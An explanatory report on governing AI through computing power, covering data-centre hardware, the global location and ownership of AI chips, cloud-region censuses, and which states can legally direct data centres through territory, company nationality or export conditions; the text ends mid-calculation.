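# Compute and data-centre hosting in international AI governance

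## Why do governments try to govern AI through computing power?

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through computing power. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. A government can act on specialised chips and the data centres that house them, rather than on software, to find out who is building advanced AI, help some builders or hold others back. Several governments already practise compute governance. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

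Every data centre is in one country (its host state), but the company that runs it may have its headquarters in another (the company's home state). The chips come from a supply chain in which a few countries provide things that others cannot quickly replace. Compute is therefore as much a matter of foreign policy as of regulation.

### What is inside an AI data centre, and who takes part

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the industry through satellite images and permits, counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. That hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to render images, or custom chips such as Google's TPU. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. Fast network links connect them so that thousands of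 chips can work on one job.

Packing chips close together lets them communicate faster but concentrates their heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside expel it. A substation brings in power from the grid. If the grid fails, batteries cover the first minutes before diesel generators take over. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of such a facility at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

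A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes it. A chip owner buys it, and an operator runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. An AI developer uses the chips to build or run a model, and end users send that model their requests, usually without knowing where the chips are. Google fills nearly all of these roles itself, but often different companies fill them. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that about 40 per cent of data centres were "colocation" sites, where a specialist company supplies power, cooling and security for other people's machines. The owner of the machines may also rent them out over the internet. This is cloud computing, a market that the "hyperscalers" Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* that OpenAI,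 an American developer, has signed up for dedicated capacity from the Australian company Firmus at two sites in Malaysia, an arrangement that involves three countries even without counting where the chips came from.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training uses data to adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Inference is running the finished model for users. One training run takes far more computation than one answer to a user, but there are so many users that inference uses most AI compute.

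The size of a training run is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro, at 38 trillion operations per second, would need about 400,000 years to do as many.

A FLOP count measures a finished quantity of work, as kilometres measure a journey. The capacity of a data centre is a speed, and the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is

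H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵),

where the divisor is the peak speed of one H100. A site that Oracle owns on the Indonesian island of Batam has an estimated peak of 1.67 × 10²⁰ operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*, and dividing gives about 84,000 H100e. For the world as a whole, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a figure in January 2026 of more than 15 million. These are speeds on paper. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the unit as an imperfect proxy, since real performance can diverge from the specification.

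### The argument for compute

The fullest statement of the case comes from nineteen researchers in universities, non-profits and industry, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with how much compute matters. The amount behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and "scaling laws" describe how a model's performance on its training objective improves smoothly as developers add compute, data and size. (The same laws are a poorer guide to performance on any particular task.)

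Sastry and colleagues argue that governments need some control over AI development because harmful use, the usual target of product regulation, is too hard to see. A single copy of a model can run on relatively few chips, and someone who steals the weights will not register with a regulator. Some harms, such as those from a pathogen design, can also spread well beyond the place where the model runs. Controlling development requires an input that governments can track or restrict. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had argued in 2023 that no such input exists, because inspectors could count nuclear weapons, while advances in AI take place in human minds. Sastry and colleagues quote them and in effect reply that, although the ideas may be intangible, turning them into frontier models takes physical machines.

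The reply rests on four properties.

One reason governments try to govern AI through computing power is that large AI data centres are hard to hide. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote of clusters drawing dozens of megawatts; the largest site Epoch AI now tracks, Amazon's at New Carlisle in Indiana, draws 1,037. Analysts can recognise such sites from above by their cooling units, rows of generators and substations. Datasets, algorithms and model weights leave no such trace. However, the activity inside a data centre is much harder to detect than the building. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a 473-megawatt site in the Malaysian state of Johor, the fifth largest the organisation knows of, and lists its chip owner as unknown.

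Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are also rivalrous, meaning that two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. Data, algorithms and model weights are excludable only while their owners keep them secret. Once they are published or stolen, copies cost almost nothing, and withdrawing the original changes little. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A developer that cannot buy chips may, however, still be able to rent remote access to them, and excluding that developer then depends on what the operator knows and is willing to do.

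Governments try to govern AI through computing power partly because they can measure it. Chips can be counted, and their data sheets list their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. A law can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or limit applies. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). There is no comparable unit for the worth of an algorithm or the skill of a research team. However, a threshold measures the computation used in training, which only roughly predicts a model's capability.

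One reason governments focus on computing power is that a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but that figure excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the tighter bottlenecks are in manufacturing. Data, by contrast, comes from many sources. Few developers make frontier models, but a copied model no longer depends on its developer.

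Sastry and colleagues sum up the comparison in a grid of ratings:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements by people with a stake in the matter, since several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI. In their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and two co-authors call suspicion about this "healthy" and add that many of the mechanisms have had only cursory study. The comparison with other inputs seems sound, since nobody has proposed a way to count or confiscate an algorithm. But compute could be easier to govern than data and still be hard to govern. *Hardware-Level Governance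 of AI Compute* (2026) makes the sharper criticism that existing policies assume controls on hardware are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

### Three uses

Sastry and colleagues name three ways a government could use compute to govern AI. One is to gain visibility into who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could, for example, require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute and to report the largest jobs. Cloud companies already have much of this information because they bill by the chip-hour.

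A government can also influence who builds which AI systems by changing who has access to compute. The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers outside the big companies computing they could not otherwise afford. Export controls restrict access, and Sastry and colleagues class them as "negative redistribution".

The third use is enforcement, where the proposals are well ahead of existing hardware. One proposed chip would exchange data at full speed with only a limited number of other chips. It would still handle small jobs, but nobody could efficiently join thousands of these chips into a cluster for a frontier training run. No such chip existed when Heim, Anderljung and Belfield described the idea in March 2024, and Sastry and colleagues call built-in controls of this kind "highly speculative".

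### Risks and limits the authors concede

Much of the 2024 paper warns against overusing compute governance. Monitoring computation can expose personal information and trade secrets, and a regulator that collected reports on every frontier training run would be a prime target for spies. Customer checks could slow ordinary business as more of the industry grows past the threshold. The most serious worry is that an authority able to decide who may use computing power could entrench incumbents or serve an authoritarian state, because the four properties make compute as easy to control for bad purposes as for good ones. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing from the perspective of collective ownership, also argues that states and corporations tend to take exclusive control of resources that are easy to meter and deny to others.

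Compute controls can also miss capable or dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with one GPU and $200. Those shut out by the controls have smuggled chips, rented them abroad or used weaker ones, and in the long run they have reason to build their own supply chain. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as scaling keeps improving performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) disputes this, arguing that developers can now increase capability with extra computation at inference.

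Their main safeguard is a narrow scope. They estimate that AI chips for data centres were under 1 per cent of high-end chips made in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules for these chips could leave nearly all computing unaffected. They would also reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

### A data centre in Johor

A single data centre can involve several governments. In a hypothetical case, an American cloud company runs a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and owns its 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which were designed in the United States and made by TSMC in Taiwan. That is about as many as a 20-megawatt site can hold, on Pilz and Heim's figures. A developer headquartered in China rents the whole cluster remotely, so no chips enter China. Its engineers, working from China, train a language model on the cluster and then run it on the same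 chips for customers in several other countries. If the cluster sustains 30 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, the training run passes 10²⁵ operations after about 24 days.

In November 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that a company named Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips at a Johor data centre on behalf of the Chinese group Alibaba. New US restrictions on remote access now threaten Malaysian projects that rely on Chinese demand, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

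Malaysia might claim a say over the invented site because the building, its power supply and its staff are in Malaysia. The United States is the home state of both the operator and the chip designer. Taiwan could base a claim on the chip factory, and the Netherlands on the machines inside it. China is the developer's home state and can reach its engineers. The operator can cut the connection regardless of what any government wants. If some of the customers live in the European Union, the model will already exceed the AI Act's compute threshold when it becomes available there.

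## Where are the AI data centres, and who owns them?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of all AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent, including chips China makes itself, is in China. The other 18 per cent or so is in the rest of the world.

American companies also own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This is close to the share of compute located in the United States, but the two figures cover different sets of chips, because the five companies also build abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

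Nobody publishes a full inventory of AI chips, so researchers have to reconstruct one from customs forms, company accounts and cloud companies' product listings, each of which has its own gaps.

### Shares by country

The 72 per cent figure combines customs records, which cover chips that cross a border, with data on domestic production. Customs records alone would give a very different figure. World Trade Atlas warns that the trade codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) adds up 2023 imports under one broad chip code, and ranks Hong Kong first, with the United States at only 4.9 per cent. Hong Kong re-exports much of what it imports, and a GPU that enters the United States inside a finished server falls under a different code.

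Two countries can also record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Anyone relying on Malaysia's records would place more than $3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

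Even accurate import figures do not show whether the chips are running. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile is roughly 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

That is a large amount for China. Chinese companies owned a little over a million H100e at the end of 2025, or just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share is half the customs-based estimate, partly because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share to about 8 per cent, although the smuggling estimate is very uncertain.

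Estimates of a country's share of computing capacity depend on the unit as much as on the records used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China at about 11 per cent of world capacity in gigawatts and about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents. The share is larger in gigawatts because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same computation. Gigawatts are more useful for planning a power grid, while H100 equivalents are more useful for judging who could train a frontier model.

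Researchers may also not know about some Chinese sites. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. The known Chinese sites are much smaller than the American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre.

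Europe 2031 estimates that Europe's share is about 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025, and that most of it is in the Nordic countries. The estimate is based on a list of existing and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts, which will include some projects that are never built and miss some that are unannounced.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by first using the accounts of Nvidia and other chip companies to work out how many chips they have delivered. It then divides these among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing hardware, and least confident about Amazon's in-house Trainium chips.

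Google owns the most AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Each of the top American hyperscalers owns more AI compute than all Chinese companies combined.

Ownership is a poor guide to who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Even some hyperscalers rent compute. Meta, for example, has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave. Some data centres have several owners because outside investors hold a stake through a joint venture. A government could use Epoch's figures to work out which companies it would have to deal with, but not which developers were training what.

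The ownership data also leave out location. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which divides the whole AI supply chain into 137 elements, shows that ownership and location can differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. The report adds that neither ownership nor location is enough to establish government control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent, by investment value, of the data-centre projects it covers outside the United States.

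### Counting cloud regions

Global shares are of little help to most governments because their countries' shares would round to zero. A group at Oxford therefore asked the simpler question of which countries have any AI chips for rent.

A customer who rents a machine from a cloud company has to choose a region, and the company's website lists the chips available in each one. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) examined the October 2023 listings of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries.

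They then sorted countries by the best chip available in each. The "Compute North" had Nvidia's A100 (2020) or H100, both suitable for training advanced models. It consisted of the United States, China and fifteen others, with Hong Kong counted separately. Thirteen countries formed the "Compute South", where the best chip was the V100 (2017), adequate for inference but slow for training. Everywhere else was the "Compute Desert", with no GPUs from these six companies.

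The categories were meant to show what each government could do with its territorial jurisdiction. A Compute North state could demand an audit of a model before training began in its territory, and so influence which systems reached the world market. A Compute South state could decide which finished models ran on local machines. A state in the Desert could do neither, although a rich one might build its own computers or use its diplomatic influence. Norway and Finland were both in the Desert. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, so were more than half of OECD member countries.

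Those counts are now out of date, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, around 60 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in the past year.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the exercise with nine providers, adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. The regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training and nine had chips suited only to inference.

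Some differences between the two censuses may come from changes in what they counted. The number of European Union regions with AI chips rose from 11 to 27, but part of that rise may come from adding European providers to the second census. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a GPU region in 2023, but only Brazil had one in the second census. Either providers had retired their old chips in the other three countries or the second census no longer counted those chips.

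The measures give very different pictures of the two leading countries:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% (five hyperscalers alone) | just over 5% |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | 22 of 101 | 27 of 101 |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2025 census (ITPro) | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 |

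China led in the first census because the census gave every region the same weight, whether it held a few dozen GPUs or many thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore asked ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, how many chips the regions held. None would or could give a number, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so correcting for size would widen the American lead.

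The censuses also exclude everything outside the public cloud, including the clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves and government supercomputers. Finland had no cloud region with GPUs in 2023, but it had LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The first census also left out Google's TPUs, which now make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

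*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, set out the method, which the OECD has since automated. Software now queries the cloud companies' systems about each "availability zone", a subdivision of a region, and grades the zone by its best chip. The grades are coarse, so a zone with Nvidia's A100s gets the same top grade as one with its far newer B300s. The OECD has not yet added Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave.

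### Three meanings of "sovereign" compute

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also distinguish three things a government might mean by compute sovereignty: having data centres on its territory, having domestic companies own them, and having domestic companies supply the chips. A country can have many data centres even if foreign companies own most of them and supply the chips.

Thirty-three countries have data centres on their territory, but only the United States, China and a few European countries have ones run by a domestic provider. This partly reflects which providers the census covers. All nine come from those places, and together they hold about 70 per cent of the world market, so a local cloud company in India or Brazil would not appear. The third test, which concerns the chips, is even harder to pass because most of the chips in the census are Nvidia's.

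Which level matters most depends on what a government wants, so Hawkins and colleagues do not single one out. A foreign company's data centre can make the supply of compute more secure, but it will use local electricity, water and land.

### Why training concentrates and inference spreads

US export controls explain why no Chinese cloud region offered an H100 in 2023, but not why Brazil, Switzerland and Thailand had only V100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their ten experts about this and drew two main explanations from the answers.

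One possible explanation was delay. Nvidia is American and has its strongest distribution network at home, so new chips might arrive in the United States first, in which case the gap should close with time. The other possible explanation was path dependence. Few cloud customers train large models, and the first big group of them was in the United States, so cloud companies built their largest clusters there. Clusters are expensive and have to stay busy to pay for themselves, which favours a few big sites over many small ones. When demand grew in other countries, developers could train their models in American regions with little loss of performance, so cloud companies had less reason to build elsewhere.

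The figures since then fit path dependence better than delay. Three years after the first census, the United States still has 72 per cent of the compute added worldwide since 2022. Delay is still possible, because the newest chips make up much of the total and may yet spread to other countries, but if the gap is closing, it is closing slowly.

Inference benefits more than training from being near its users. A voice assistant feels sluggish if every reply has to cross an ocean, and moving large amounts of data costs money. Older chips are also often good enough for inference. This would explain why the older V100s were spread much more evenly across the world than A100s.

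Inference is more spread out than training, but a great deal of it probably runs in the United States for customers elsewhere. Inference now uses most AI compute, and only about 28 per cent of AI compute is outside the United States. Even if every chip abroad did nothing but inference, and chips everywhere were equally busy, American data centres would still handle more than two fifths of inference. Distance also matters little for many uses. When a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer, the fraction of a second added by an undersea cable makes almost no difference.

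Rules about moving data across borders keep some training outside America. Japan, the United Kingdom and France each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s in 2023. All three have a substantial AI industry, and legal or political obstacles may have kept some developers from sending data to America. One of the experts expected European organisations to want to train GPT-4-level models on data that could not leave Europe.

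Electricity also influences where companies build. Europe 2031 predicts that companies building large sites in Europe will favour the Nordic countries for hydropower, France for nuclear power, Iberia for solar power, and old industrial areas that still have big grid connections. Whether a company builds on a site may depend on how soon it can get power there.

### The Gulf and South-East Asia

In the 2023 census, Malaysia was in the Compute South because it had a single GPU region, with V100s. It now has the giant DayOne site in Johor. Indonesia was in the same category and now has Oracle's site on Batam. Johor and Batam are both close to Singapore, which already had five GPU regions in 2023. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports that demand from Singapore was already contributing to 210 megawatts of new capacity in Malaysia.

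South-East Asia's imports are a less reliable guide to the compute it hosts. The region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware is reportedly Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners behind the company who may have ties to China. Counting those imports as South-East Asian compute means assuming that the chips stayed in the region and that Megaspeed itself controls them.

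The Gulf's position depends more on planned data centres. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in 2023 but no GPUs in any of them, so it belonged to the Compute Desert. According to Europe 2031's list, it has since announced 5 gigawatts of AI data centres, and Saudi Arabia has announced 3.5. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the Gulf would become a major host if these projects were built in full.

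Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is developing with the Emirati company G42 and others, is planned to reach 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, according to Shanaka Anslem Perera's *The Sovereign AI Stack*. The Saudi state company Humain has a deal with Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. Epoch AI warned in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

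Gulf states that invest in their own AI may still depend on American companies. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the investment that governments and their partners have disclosed in "sovereign" AI, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from an American think tank. More than three fifths of the projects in the index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those have at least one American partner.

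## Which states can give orders to a data centre?

A government may have a legal argument for controlling a data centre because the building is on its territory, because the operator or customer is one of its companies, or because the chips came from its suppliers. International law separates a state's right to make rules from its ability to enforce them, and with data centres a state often has only one of the two. Richardson and colleagues likewise point out that claiming jurisdiction does not by itself give a state control, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

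A state trying to govern AI through a data centre might order the operator to hand over records, stop serving a customer, admit inspectors or surrender the machines. Some of these orders are more likely to succeed than others.

### The host state

Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and say that every state has it, however small. Police can enter the building and arrest the staff, and the grid company can cut the power. A host state can issue all four orders without help from another government if its own law allows.

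China's intelligence law shows how broad a host state's powers can be. Under the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), intelligence officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people and examine files. They may also requisition buildings and communications equipment, paying for the use and any damage. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. According to the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), the law covers every organisation in China, whoever owns it, so a foreign company's data centre there has no exemption. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned American firms that China's newer security laws give Beijing wider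 legal grounds to access and control data they hold in China, and may compel their Chinese employees to help its intelligence services.

A host state can stop a computation more easily than it can find out what the computation is. The customer database may be at the operator's headquarters, and the customer may hold the keys to encrypted disks. Officials who seized the servers might therefore learn very little about the computation.

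Other governments cannot send their own inspectors unless the host state allows it. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2010) explains that, for practical and diplomatic reasons, a criminal investigation in another country needs at least the acquiescence of the host authorities, and preferably their help. A home state that wants evidence from a data centre abroad therefore has to ask the host or make its own company produce it.

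### The CLOUD Act

The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A company's nationality usually depends on where it has its headquarters. The state enforces its orders through whatever the company has at home, such as its executives and bank accounts, but the company must also have practical control over the machines or records that the order covers.

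The American CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known law of this type, although it does not apply strictly by nationality. It grew out of a drugs investigation in which prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for data on a server in Ireland. In July 2016 an appeals court ruled that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which the warrant was issued, did not oblige Microsoft to hand over data it kept abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the government's appeal was before the Supreme Court, according to *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a paper from the U.S. Department of Justice.

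The central sentence the Act added to the U.S. Code requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) identifies this control, rather than the data's location, as the deciding factor.

An American court must also have jurisdiction over the provider. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, so a European or Malaysian cloud company with many American customers might be within reach. An American parent company does not automatically control data held by a foreign subsidiary. The court has to look at the facts, and some of that data might be out of reach.

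The duty applies only to communications services and "remote computing services", which sell storage or processing to the public over a network. A cloud company that rents out GPUs seems to fit. The duty probably does not cover a developer running a private cluster for its own models or a colocation landlord who supplies only power and cooling.

The legal process investigators use determines what they can get. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets them subpoena a customer's name and address, session times and lengths, types of service used and means of payment. For other account records, presumably including logs of how many chips the customer rented, they can seek a court order by showing specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation. For stored contents they normally need a warrant, for which a judge must find probable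 cause that a crime has occurred. The statute also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent in. On a plain reading, that could include the weights of a model trained on uploaded data, although Congress wrote those words in 1986.

These powers could help identify the customer behind a suspicious training run. They would not support routine oversight of large runs, because investigators need a criminal case and, according to the Department of Justice, may not collect data in bulk. The Act also does not require a provider to decrypt anything.

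A power to demand data also does not include a power to control computation. A provider can preserve, back up and disclose everything the Act requires and still leave the customer's job running. That central sentence does not allow a government to stop a training run or limit the number of chips it uses. To do that, Washington would need a different law, such as a sanctions or export rule that forbids the company to serve the customer.

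Other countries besides the United States claim the power to demand data stored abroad. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to be able to compel companies on their territory to produce data that the companies control. The convention had more than 60 members when the US Department of Justice wrote about it, and the department lists Australia, Brazil, France and the United Kingdom among the countries that apply this power to data stored abroad. The same operator can therefore receive valid demands from several governments.

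### China's intelligence law abroad

China's National Intelligence Law imposes a broader duty and defines the procedure in much less detail. Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 10 authorises the agencies to work at home and abroad. The articles on assistance do not mention where data is stored or require a judge's approval, although the law requires officers to respect human rights and not to exceed their powers.

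The duty to assist under China's National Intelligence Law may extend to a Chinese company's data centre overseas, depending on how the law is interpreted. The law firm Mannheimer Swartling argues that it could, noting that China's Cyber Security Law is expressly limited to Chinese territory while the intelligence law is not. In the firm's view, Beijing could claim jurisdiction over the foreign subsidiary directly, call on Chinese citizens who work there, or press the parent company to instruct the subsidiary and, if necessary, replace its managers. The firm relied on an English translation and on international law, and did not assess how Chinese courts or agencies would read the statute. Carlsson (2025) adds in *Kinas underrättelselag* that several of China's related security laws also apply outside its borders.

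"Support" and "assistance" are broad enough to cover more than handing over files. An agency might ask an operator for computing time, or for discreet access to a customer's work. But the request has to serve intelligence work, so this law is a poor basis for general rules about who may train which models. The powers to enter and requisition premises would also be of little use abroad without the host country's consent. Mannheimer Swartling reads the law as not extending to a non-Chinese parent company abroad merely because it has a subsidiary in China.

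### Conditions on exported chips

A supplier state can claim authority over a data centre through the hardware it exports, whoever owns the centre and wherever it is. Before allowing an export, it can make the buyer promise to keep records, turn away certain customers or admit inspectors. Inspections would still need the host country's permission, and the supplier state cannot seize chips there.

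A supplier state cannot switch off ordinary chips after delivery, so enforcement relies mainly on what the buyer still wants from it, such as the next shipment, spare parts or access to its market. The threat of withholding these can be serious because the industry is expanding so fast. A data centre cut off from new chips would keep its existing capacity but would soon be small and slow compared with its competitors.

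Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project in their survey for which they had GPU information. They regard export controls as the most far-reaching American means of influencing AI abroad, followed by authority over operators. Authority over operators has the advantage that a government can use it to regulate chips that are already installed. Export controls may also weaken if foreign buyers find substitutes.

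Rules that still apply to goods once they are in foreign hands can provoke disputes about jurisdiction. Mannheimer Swartling mentions similar criticism of American secondary sanctions, which apply to "any person", including people who are not American nationals. A buyer who accepted the conditions in exchange for a licence has less reason to object, but the host government did not agree to them.

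### Who operates data centres outside the United States?

The nationality principle is more useful to a government when its companies run more data centres. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure this by searching for projects in 193 countries. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with a combined investment of $360 billion.

The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country's "sovereign compute projects", then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They used investment as a proxy for compute because few projects publish their chip numbers.

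| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the total value. The researchers found few countries with both American and Chinese operators. The investment they could link to either was all American in 26 countries, all Chinese in eight (including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh) and mixed in five.

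The operators behind 36 per cent of the investment in this sample are unidentified. The American share is 48 per cent if none of them is American and 84 per cent if all are, while the Chinese share could be anywhere from 5 to 41 per cent. American companies therefore lead Chinese ones in this sample, and have a majority of the AI investment, however the unidentified share is divided.

The evidence that foreign companies run most of the world's data centres outside America is weaker. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share at about 53 per cent of investment, but this combines American operators with all Chinese ones, even those working inside China. Chinese companies' projects outside China make up only about 1 per cent of investment. Without Chinese companies' projects inside China, the foreign share falls to 49 per cent, and if the unidentified operators were all domestic, domestic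 companies would have a slight majority.

The sample has biases. Asking about "sovereign" projects may favour those that governments like to publicise, and some countries, especially China, underreport their computing facilities. Many entries have no investment figure, and some projects were only planned. The researchers also counted Equinix, a colocation company, among the operators. A company that mainly rents out space and power can shut its tenants out, but may know little about what they compute. More than half of the AI compute ever sold has reached buyers since the survey ended.

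Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's compute:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

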